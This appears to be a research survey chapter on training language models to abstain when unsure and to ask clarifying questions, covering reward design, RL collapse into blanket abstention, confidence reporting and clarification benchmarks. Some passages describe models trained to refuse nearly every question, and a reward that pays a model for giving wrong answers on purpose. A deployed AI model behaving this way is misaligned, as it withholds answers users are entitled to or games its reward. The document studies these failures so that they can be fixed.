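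A bad grader can also lead a model to abstain on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced their grading model with a simple rule-based program, Llama abstained on about 96% of the questions, and the published scores imply that it gave no right answers. Such a program can mark a right answer as wrong because of its wording, so answering seems never to earn a reward.

### Why the reward can rise while the model stops answering

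Che, Yuan and colleagues proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) that, under certain conditions, collapses like these are the expected result of training rather than accidents of tuning.

If a model gets half of its training questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time, and $L = 4.5$, answering everything earns an average of −1.61 points per question. Answering only the easy half earns 0.36, and abstaining on everything earns 0.

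A model that calculated perfectly would answer the easy half. But training changes the model in small steps, and a step that makes it more likely to abstain on every question improves its score immediately. If its tendency to answer depends partly on something all questions share, penalties on the hard questions also make it less likely to answer the easy ones. The average reward then climbs steadily from −1.61 towards 0, which looks like improvement to a developer even as the model stops answering. By the end of this climb, it almost never gives the correct answers that would earn more than abstaining, so learning nearly stops.

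Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies. This penalty is too small to prevent constant abstention, even when the starting model answers nearly everything. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, always abstaining has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.12) \approx 2.1$. With a typical weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, far less than the model gains by always abstaining in the example. The penalty also does less to encourage answering as answers become rare, for the same reason that the reward signal fades.

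To see why, let $v$ be the model's readiness to answer a question, so that it answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Let $v_0$ be the starting model's readiness, $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty, and $m = (1+L)q - L$ the average reward for answering. Training then pushes $v$ up or down in proportion to

$$\sigma'(v)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr).$$

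The factor $\sigma'(v)$ multiplies both the reward's contribution, $m$, and the penalty's, $\beta(v - v_0)$. It falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Che and colleagues found that the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, which produces the smooth, reassuring curve.

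If every question had its own separate $v$, a small $\sigma'(v)$ would only slow learning down, because the reward would still push in the right direction on each easy question. The collapse needs three conditions together:

- Answering every training question loses points on average, which means that the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared internal signal with a limited range.
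- The model itself chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

In the models that Che and colleagues analysed, removing any one of these prevented the collapse. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would also keep the answer rate from reaching zero, but standard training doesn't do this.

### How group comparisons can move the threshold to one half

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as TruthRL does, causes a separate problem. Suppose a model has nearly stopped answering, so that a group of $G$ replies contains one answer with reward $r$ and $G-1$ abstentions with reward 0. The group's average is $r/G$ and its standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

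$$A = \frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \text{sign}(r)\,\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The size of the reward cancels out. In a group of eight, a right answer that earns 1 point has an advantage of 2.65, and a wrong answer that loses 9 points has an advantage of −2.65. Gains and losses count equally, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. With $L = 4.5$, the model would learn to answer questions when its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, although it should abstain from these under the rule.

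This happens only when answers average well below one per group. Methods that subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation keep the intended threshold, but they can still collapse.

### Testing the collapse

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They made the model's first token either answer or abstain, and they chose a mix of questions on which answering every question loses points. They did not divide by the standard deviation.

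On 500 separate questions that the smaller model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. It stayed near zero through the final step, 8,000, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions in a control experiment, the median stayed at 100%, which confirms that this signal had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

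The larger model also collapsed by the tenth step but recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The collapse is therefore not always permanent, but this was only one run, and few developers would continue training for that long.

TruthRL's success doesn't contradict these results. It uses $L = 1$, for which the threshold is already one half, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change it. Che and colleagues add that carefully chosen questions, or questions with documents, may not meet the first condition. Llama's results on CRAG fit this, since with documents it gave more right answers than wrong before training.

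Qwen's result without documents is harder to explain. Its average score on CRAG was −0.17 before training, but afterwards it still answered a third of the questions and got about three quarters of those right. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same reward on the same questions caused a total collapse at one batch size but not at others, so the conditions seem to make a collapse likely but not certain. A model may also separate easy questions from hard ones better when it replies in free form than when it makes its choice in the first token. Che and colleagues did not test free-form replies.

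### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose that the model should never abstain during training. It answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and the operator later shows only the answers whose confidence is above $L/(1+L)$. An operator who wants a different threshold can change it without retraining the model. (Who should set it is a matter for the section on the costs of abstention.)

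The reward for the confidence report is the Brier rule,

$$1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a question with a 30% chance of being right, reporting 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and reporting 0.9 earns only 0.43. The push on the report is $2(q - c)$, which always points towards the true probability and disappears only when the report is accurate. Because the model always answers, every question also keeps providing information about whether it was right.

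Used alone, the Brier rule can reward a model for giving wrong answers. A model that is right with probability $q$ and reports that confidence accurately scores $1 - q(1-q)$ on average, which is lowest at $q = 0.5$. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time could therefore score higher by getting it wrong every time and reporting zero confidence. To prevent this, Che and colleagues add a bonus for a right answer and prove that it must be worth more than 1 point.

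With a bonus of 2 points, the smaller Qwen model improved on the mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. Its coverage, the share of questions on which the operator would show an answer, rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. However, the confidence came from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, and Che and colleagues did not test their method on a model that states its confidence in words.

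### Making trained abstention work

Other researchers have had good results keeping abstention as a choice during training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their version Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each of six penalties, on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it should preserve the chosen thresholds.

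With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and gave about 15% wrong answers. With a penalty of $L = 1$, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and its wrong answers fell below 2%. With $L = 10$, its abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then returned to 10% by step 300. With $L = 20$, it abstained on everything and never recovered.

These results agree well with Che and colleagues' first condition. The model trained without a penalty was right on 84% of the puzzles, and at that accuracy answering everything is no longer worthwhile once $L$ is above about 5. The two penalties that caused problems are well above that threshold, though the model's accuracy was presumably lower when training began. The temporary spike at $L = 10$ also resembles the larger Qwen model's late recovery.

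On harder mathematics problems, raising the penalty $L$ from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems. With $L = 1$, it got 6.25% wrong and still got 87.6% right, about one point less than without a penalty.

Training one model per penalty takes a lot of compute, but the models can be combined. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one after each abstention. This reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty. When they trained a single model and stated the penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

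Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, had more success with a single model. They too found that ordinary reinforcement learning could end in total abstention, in a maze, in mathematics and in the game Minesweeper. Their solution, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes. Let $p_S$ be the probability of success on a task, $p_E$ the probability of an error and $c$ the value of abstaining, where success is worth 1 and an error 0. Training maximizes

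$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1 - p_E).$$

The logarithm gives rare successes a large weight, so the signal doesn't fade when the model has nearly stopped answering. As a side effect, when a question's chance of success $q$ is below $c$, the expression is highest if the model answers with probability $(1-c)/(1-q)$, not zero. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the model maximizes it by answering 40% of the time.

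Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the error rate fell from 79.1% with the least cautious instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The prompt affected behavior far more than it did in Mohamadi and colleagues' single model, perhaps because Arora and colleagues described the desired caution in words and used a different training objective.

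Both groups compared their methods with the earlier RLCR, which rewards right answers and accurate confidence reports, then applies a threshold to the reported confidence. Reinforced Hesitation scored higher whenever errors were penalized, and GracefulRL gave more right answers with fewer errors. These results are evidence against confidence reports as a general solution, but they aren't conclusive, because Arora and colleagues' version of RLCR gives a bonus of exactly 1 point for a right answer. According to Che and colleagues' analysis, a bonus of that size makes the incentive to get hard questions right shrink to nothing as the reported confidence approaches zero.

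### Trained abstention against a separate filter

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that decides which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared such a filter with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B.

For the filter, the study asked the original model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. It then calibrated this confidence on 500 questions so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. The study also trained a selector, a copy of the model that learned to judge answers from 8,000 examples marked right or wrong. The four reinforcement learning variants differed in group size and in how they used the threshold.

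At a threshold $t$, the reward was $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The figures below are for TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers shown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
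| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector showed more answers than the filter, and fewer of them were wrong. Reinforcement learning improved greatly on the prompt alone, but its results varied so much between runs that the comparisons among the four variants were inconclusive. The test was also small, with only 504 questions per run. Terven and colleagues also point to a weakness in the reward. If every reply in a group is an answer, changing the threshold $t$ shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and comparing them with the group's average cancels the shift. The threshold therefore has no direct effect until the model starts to abstain.

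The selector works like Che and colleagues' confidence reports, in that the model always answers and something else determines what the user sees. Training three selectors took under two hours, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours.

But none of the methods was reliable on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector scored −0.012 and every other method scored lower, so an operator would have done better to show no answers. Grading by exact wording caused part of the shortfall. When a reviewer checked a sample of responses and corrected the marks, the selector's score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

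### From obscure facts to nonsense

Most of these experiments used questions that have answers, so they show what a model learns about unfamiliar inputs, not about nonsense. There is some evidence that this learning transfers. Arora and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on AbstentionBench. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions that call for it and on few others. The score rose from 0.47 with an optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. The standard chat version of the same model scored 0.59.

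*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained on 656 CRAG questions, all of which had answers, and increased the advantage of abstaining when most attempts at a question failed. In a single training run, the method beat TruthRL's reward on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 test sets.

False premises are likely to remain difficult for both approaches. Rewarding abstention teaches a model to withhold answers that would probably be marked wrong, and a confidence report estimates the probability that an answer would be marked wrong. Wagner's results suggest that this probability is a poor guide to whether a premise is false.

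## Training models to ask clarifying questions

Current models rarely ask what a user means, even when a request leaves out most of the information the model needs. Training with simulated users can change this, and it works much better than instructing a model to ask more questions, which makes it ask about complete requests almost as often as vague ones. But the simulated users always have a definite request in mind, so this training teaches models little about meaningless inputs.

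### When a question is worth asking

A model can abstain once it recognizes that it can't give a good answer, but to ask a useful question it must also work out which missing information would solve the problem and judge whether getting it is worth the user's time. For example, a model might recognize that it can't calculate a dog's dose of prednisone but ask for the dog's breed instead of its weight. QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark, leaves one necessary fact out of each problem and tests whether the model can pick the missing fact.

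Suppose a user asks for the roster of "the Giants". The model estimates a 60% chance that this means the New York football team and a 40% chance that it means the San Francisco baseball team. The user gains 1 point from the right roster and 0 from the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points by having to answer a question. Giving the football roster earns 0.6 points on average. Asking first earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points, so the model should ask. If it were 95% sure that the user meant football, answering would earn 0.95 points on average, so it should answer without asking.

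More generally, let $p$ be the probability of the likelier meaning, $k$ the cost of asking and $L$ the loss from acting on the wrong meaning. Asking earns $1-k$ and acting at once earns $p-(1-p)L$, so asking is better exactly when

$$(1-p)(1+L) > k.$$

With $k = 0.1$ and no loss for a mistake, the model should ask whenever $p$ is below 90%. If a mistake loses the model 9 points, it should ask whenever $p$ is below 99%.

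This assumes that the model knows both rosters and that the user can answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions about incomplete software issues, therefore separates questions the user could answer from those the user probably couldn't answer and those the issue already answers.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of asking question $a$ after conversation $h$:

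$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

Here $o$ is the user's reply, $y$ is what the model finally produces and $U(y)$ is its value to the user. The first term is the highest expected value the model can achieve with the reply, and the second is the highest it can achieve without it. In the Giants example, these are 1 and 0.6, so asking the question adds 0.4 points before subtracting the penalty for asking.

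In the formula, a question's value depends on its effect on the result, which can differ from how much uncertainty it removes. For example, if a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast, asking what wood the table is made of would remove some uncertainty, but the answer would hardly matter unless the picture was for a furniture catalogue.

### How often current models ask

Earlier benchmarks such as CLAMBER (2024) used questions with several possible readings. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduced VagueBench, which tests requests that are missing information. They collected 4,930 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and wrote two vaguer versions of each. For example, one request asked for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version left out the goal ("Work on this article,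 five bullet points…"), and the second also left out the details ("Help me work on this article"). They kept 250 requests, each in all three versions, for testing.

When both the goal and details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked a question 11% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. When only the goal was missing, they asked 2%, 9% and 2% of the time, respectively. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters asked even less often, and the larger ones showed no clear advantage.

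The benchmark counts asking as the only right response to a vague request, which is too strict. A general answer that states its assumptions can be more useful than a question, especially if the user is only starting to explore a subject. But models that almost never ask will also fail to ask when a wrong assumption would ruin the answer.

### Why preference training discourages questions

In ordinary preference training, a rater compares two possible next replies. Suppose a user asks for the Giants' roster, and one reply gives the football team's roster while the other asks which Giants the user means. The question looks like a delay next to a finished answer, because it becomes useful only in the following turn, which the rater never sees. This gives a further advantage to confident answers, which raters may already prefer.

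Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models seldom ask. Nobody seems to have tested the idea by measuring how often one model asks at each stage of its training.

Scoring only the immediate reply can penalize clarifying questions, as an example in Wu, Galley and colleagues' *CollabLLM* (2025) shows. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code at once, but the code also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked how to split the text and how to handle errors. A model judge that scored each reply on its own for helpfulness preferred the first. When the score included the next few simulated turns, the second did much better because it led to code that passed every test.

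### Scoring a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to rate the conversation one exchange later. For each question in their training set, they had several acceptable answers from different people, and they treated each answer as what one user wanted. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A second model plays each user in turn and replies to every clarifying question.
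3. The model answers again with that reply in view.
4. Each clarifying question receives a score equal to the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer receives its own share, and wins ties so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.

Preference training then favours the options with higher scores. The table shows results on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, about 60% of which are ambiguous. The score is F1, which is 100 if the model's answers match everything the simulated users wanted.

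| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then ratings one exchange later | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn ratings came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. They had little consistent effect, while the later ratings improved all three models by 5 to 7 points. Both kinds of rating here compared clarifying questions with each other, so the table shows that single-turn ratings are poor at picking good questions, but not how much they discourage asking.

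Some of the improvement may come from the simulated user, which can see the desired answer when it writes its reply. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it, and real people who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, which needed no clarification. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general, but hints from the simulated user could also explain some of this rise.

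They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched people's judgments about which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering directly when the question was unambiguous and its answer was right. The training partly explains the weak match with people's judgments. It rewards a clarifying question only if the model can use the reply, and the model may not be able to do so even when the user's question is ambiguous.

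An earlier method, STaR-GATE (2024), trained a model on its own conversations with simulated users, using only those that made an ideal final response most likely. When Zhang, Knox and Choi scored questions by likelihood in a similar way, all three models did worse than with scoring based on whether the final answer was right, though the difference was small for Llama 3.

### Longer conversations

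Wu and colleagues extended the idea to writing, programming and mathematics. For each candidate reply from Llama 3.1 8B, they simulated a few further turns with GPT-4o mini as the user. The reward combined task success with a model judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Because the reward includes interactivity directly, the training may encourage some questions that don't improve the result.

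Training raised the share of coding tasks solved from 9.3% to 13.0% and of mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5%, while the model wrote less text per conversation. A prompt that encouraged questions produced about half of the improvement in coding and a quarter of that in mathematics.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the prompted version, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model also sometimes asked for information participants had already given.

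### Rewarding the information a question recovers

Newer methods hide known pieces of information from the model and reward it for recovering them by asking questions. In DialogGRPO, a method by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, training is preceded by a step in which a stronger model that can see the hidden information writes several possible questions for each point in a conversation. A simulated user reveals a piece of information only if a question asks for it. The method scores each question on what it recovers immediately and on how well the conversations that follow it go, with a small deduction for every turn.

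Training gives the most weight to questions that scored above the average for their stage of the conversation. When questions earned no points for later results, the final answers covered less of what the user wanted, which suggests that the model had learned to collect whatever was easiest to get.

Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded Qwen3-8B for the share of those details that appeared in its final description. When the model could ask one question per missing detail and a simulated user answered them all, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 15% before training and 14% after, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

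The trained model also did better with people, though the improvement was smaller. In a study with 76 participants, each person described a photograph to the assistant and answered its questions for as long as they liked. An image generator then made a picture from the assistant's final description. With the trained model, participants answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The trained model's questions also made the pictures more similar to the photographs, by 0.016 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.009 for the original model's questions.

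However, each question took more effort. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and participants wrote longer replies. A single question could ask for more information, and fewer questions appeared to call for only a yes or no.

In this study the model asked a question every turn until the participant stopped it, so the study didn't test whether the model could stop at the right time. In tests with simulated users, the trained models could choose when to stop asking. They tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details than when they had to ask one question per missing detail.

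### Prompting compared with training

VagueBench includes the complete requests, so it allows a direct comparison. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tried several methods on Qwen3.5-27B. The last column shows sensitivity ($d'$), which compares how often the model asks for clarification when the goal and details are missing with how often it does so when the request is complete.

| Version | Asks if goal is missing | Asks if goal and details are missing | Asks about complete requests | $d'$ |
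|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.1 |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.1 |
| Supervised training on the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 2.6 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 3.0 |

With the prompt, the model asked about complete requests more often than about those with only the goal missing. This suggests that the prompt made the model more willing to ask but no better at recognizing when to, although Zhang, Bao and colleagues conclude that it reveals an ability the model already has. System prompts had much the same effect on safety refusals, where they changed how readily models refused more than how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

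Training greatly improved recognition on this benchmark, but the training and test requests were produced by the same process of deletion and rewriting, so the model may have learned to recognize signs of that process. On AmbigQA, which it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%. Judging from the published scores, roughly two thirds of its clarifying questions there were about ambiguous queries. Asking at random would have achieved around 60%, because that is the share of AmbigQA queries that are ambiguous.

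CollabLLM's results fall in between. The model was trained on programming tasks and then tested on a different set of questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the others, compared with 16% and 10% before training. Its $d'$ rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, but its criterion fell from 1.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o, without this training, had a $d'$ of about 0.7 and hardly ever asked. The training seems to carry over to new kinds of question mostly as a greater willingness to ask.

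A third approach leaves the model unchanged and estimates, each time, whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called REVOIR, which has the model list several things the user might mean and estimate how likely each is. The model then drafts possible questions, simulates the user's replies and estimates how much each question would improve its final response. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected improvement is enough to justify asking it.

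They tested the method on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, Llama 3.1 70B with this method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a version trained to ask questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, the method satisfied 50% to 52%. However, it requires many calls to the model for each decision.

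On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers did not consistently improve with more reasoning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer instead of considering whether to ask.

### When it is better to answer first

The Giants calculation assumed that the conversation ends with the model's answer. In a chat, the user can reply "No, the baseball team". If a correction costs the user $m$ points, answering first earns

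$$1 - (1-p)\,m.$$

Even if the model loses 0.2 points for each correction, twice as much as for a question, giving the football roster earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92 points on average. That is slightly more than the 0.9 points for asking, because 60% of users won't need to correct anything. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. The total rose with every other method in this test.

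Users can only correct a mistake they notice, though. They will spot the wrong team's roster at once but may miss the wrong drug's dosage. This is a good reason for the model to state its assumption.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this rule is a guideline, which means that context alone can override it. If a user has always wanted quick guesses, the model could therefore give one without being told to again. OpenAI's examples from the first section fit the calculation above, since the model should assume the likely meaning of Rochester and ask about the Giants.

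OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends a more specific instruction, which tells the model to say that a request is ambiguous and then either ask one to three precise questions or give two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. Giving interpretations works well in the Giants example, since two short rosters take little longer to read than a question, but it works badly for a long report because the model would have to write a version for each interpretation.

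Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that helpfulness is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and should reflect care for people's deeper intentions. They also reject responses that hedge everything. Under these principles, a model should not silently fill an important gap in a request or ask about every small one.

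Long autonomous tasks change both sides of the calculation. A wrong assumption can affect hours of work or cause permanent damage, which raises $L$. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files. OpenAI says its models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, ask where appropriate, and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

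But asking also causes a longer delay if the user has gone to do something else and the agent has to wait. A sensible policy is for the agent to make reversible choices itself, record its assumptions and ask only about decisions that would be hard to undo. When the agent asks also matters, because a reply near the end of the task may make most of its work useless. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tracks how far into a task agents ask their first question, using simulated office tasks of 6 to 49 actions.

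It also doesn't help if an agent is uncertain but doesn't tell the user. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete tasks, counts a clarification only if the agent openly asks for information, approval or permission. Expressing uncertainty in its reasoning or stopping without explanation doesn't count.

### "Did you mean…?"

When a garbled request could mean several things, a clarifying question is often the best response. It also keeps the model from silently replacing the garbled term with a real one, because the question shows the user which real term the model would use.

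A clarifying question can lead users to accept a meaning they never had. Suppose that, among users who ask about a disease the model doesn't recognize, 60% have misspelled the name of a real disease and 40% have seen an invented name online. The model asks each of them, "Did you mean…?" and names the real disease. Everyone in the first group says yes. If half of the second group also say yes, because the suggestion sounds plausible and the model seems to know more than they do, a quarter of all the yeses are wrong. The model will then describe a real disease, perhaps accurately, to users who asked about an invented one.

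The safer response is to say that the name is unfamiliar and ask where the user came across it. The model can still offer the real disease as one possibility, but the user can now easily reject it.

A model can also accept a nonsensical premise while asking clarifying questions. If a user asks it to measure the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, it could ask which paragraphs to include and what scale to use. These questions sound careful, but they imply that fiduciary intensity can be measured. The reply would still look like a success on a test that only counts questions.

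Current training methods have no obvious way to discourage either mistake. In VagueBench, every vague request began as a complete one, so there is always a sensible meaning to recover. The simulated users know exactly what they want, deflect irrelevant questions, and never adopt a suggestion just because it sounds right. A model trained with them could learn that any puzzling request has a hidden meaning and that asking enough questions will reveal it.

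Developers could add simulated users to training whose requests rest on a mistake, or who agree too easily, and reward the model only if the user finds out that the original request made no sense. No one appears to have tried this, or to have measured how often real people accept a wrong "did you mean…?" from a chatbot.

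## What calibrated abstention costs

Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40, and it knows which are which. If it answers everything, it can expect to get 66 right (54 of the easier questions and 12 of the harder ones) and 34 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 harder questions, it can expect to get 54 right and 6 wrong.

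Abstaining avoids 28 wrong answers but gives up 12 right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs $L$, this is worth it when

$$28L > 12, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad L > \tfrac{12}{28} \approx 0.43.$$

The penalty for a wrong answer therefore has to be a little less than half the reward for a right one. The threshold formula from the section on rewards gives the same result, since a penalty of 0.43 corresponds to a threshold of 30%. Abstaining on the easier questions as well would be worthwhile only if $L$ were above 9.

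The 12 lost answers are false abstentions, and they make up 18% of the right answers the model could have given. Better calibration would not recover them, because the model's 30% estimate is already accurate for the 40 questions as a group. The estimate doesn't separate the 12 questions the model would get right from the other 28.

### Error against coverage

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and it should always appear beside the error rate among those answers. For the imaginary model, the two change together as follows:

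| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 66 | 34 | 100% | 34% |
| The 60 easier and 20 of the harder | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% |
| The 60 easier | 54 | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| 30 of the easier | 27 | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 60 chosen at random | about 40 | about 20 | 60% | 34% |

The error rate falls from 34% at full coverage to 10% at 60% coverage. Below 60% coverage it stays at 10%, because further abstention removes nine right answers for every wrong one. If a model abstained at random, its error rate would stay at 34% at every level of coverage, and it would give fewer wrong answers only because it gave fewer answers.

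A single score can hide the cost of abstaining. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99% of the time on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. A fair comparison has to measure both models when they answer the same share of questions.

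Real models separate their right and wrong answers less cleanly than the imaginary one. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence and an error rate of 25%. Its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71). To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Published AUROCs on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

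Calibration alone is a poor guide to how many correct answers a model will withhold by abstaining. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot be used to choose which answers to withhold.

### What abstention training improves

A model that gives fewer wrong answers after training may have become more cautious, better at choosing when to abstain, or better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate these effects with an exact formula for the error rate $r$ at coverage $c$:

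$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the error rate before training, when the model answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of answers training corrected minus the number it made wrong, as a share of the questions still answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong. In the 100-question example, $r_0$ is 0.34, $c$ is 0.6, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0 and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 28/40, which gives the error rate of 10%.

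They applied the formula to TruthRL, which rewards a model for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. For comparison, they put filters on the original model and adjusted them to the same coverage. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the average probability of the answer's tokens, and 84.6% for a stronger filter that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed.

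TruthRL still had the lower error rate on average, because it also answered better. $G_{\text{ans}}$ was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.1%.

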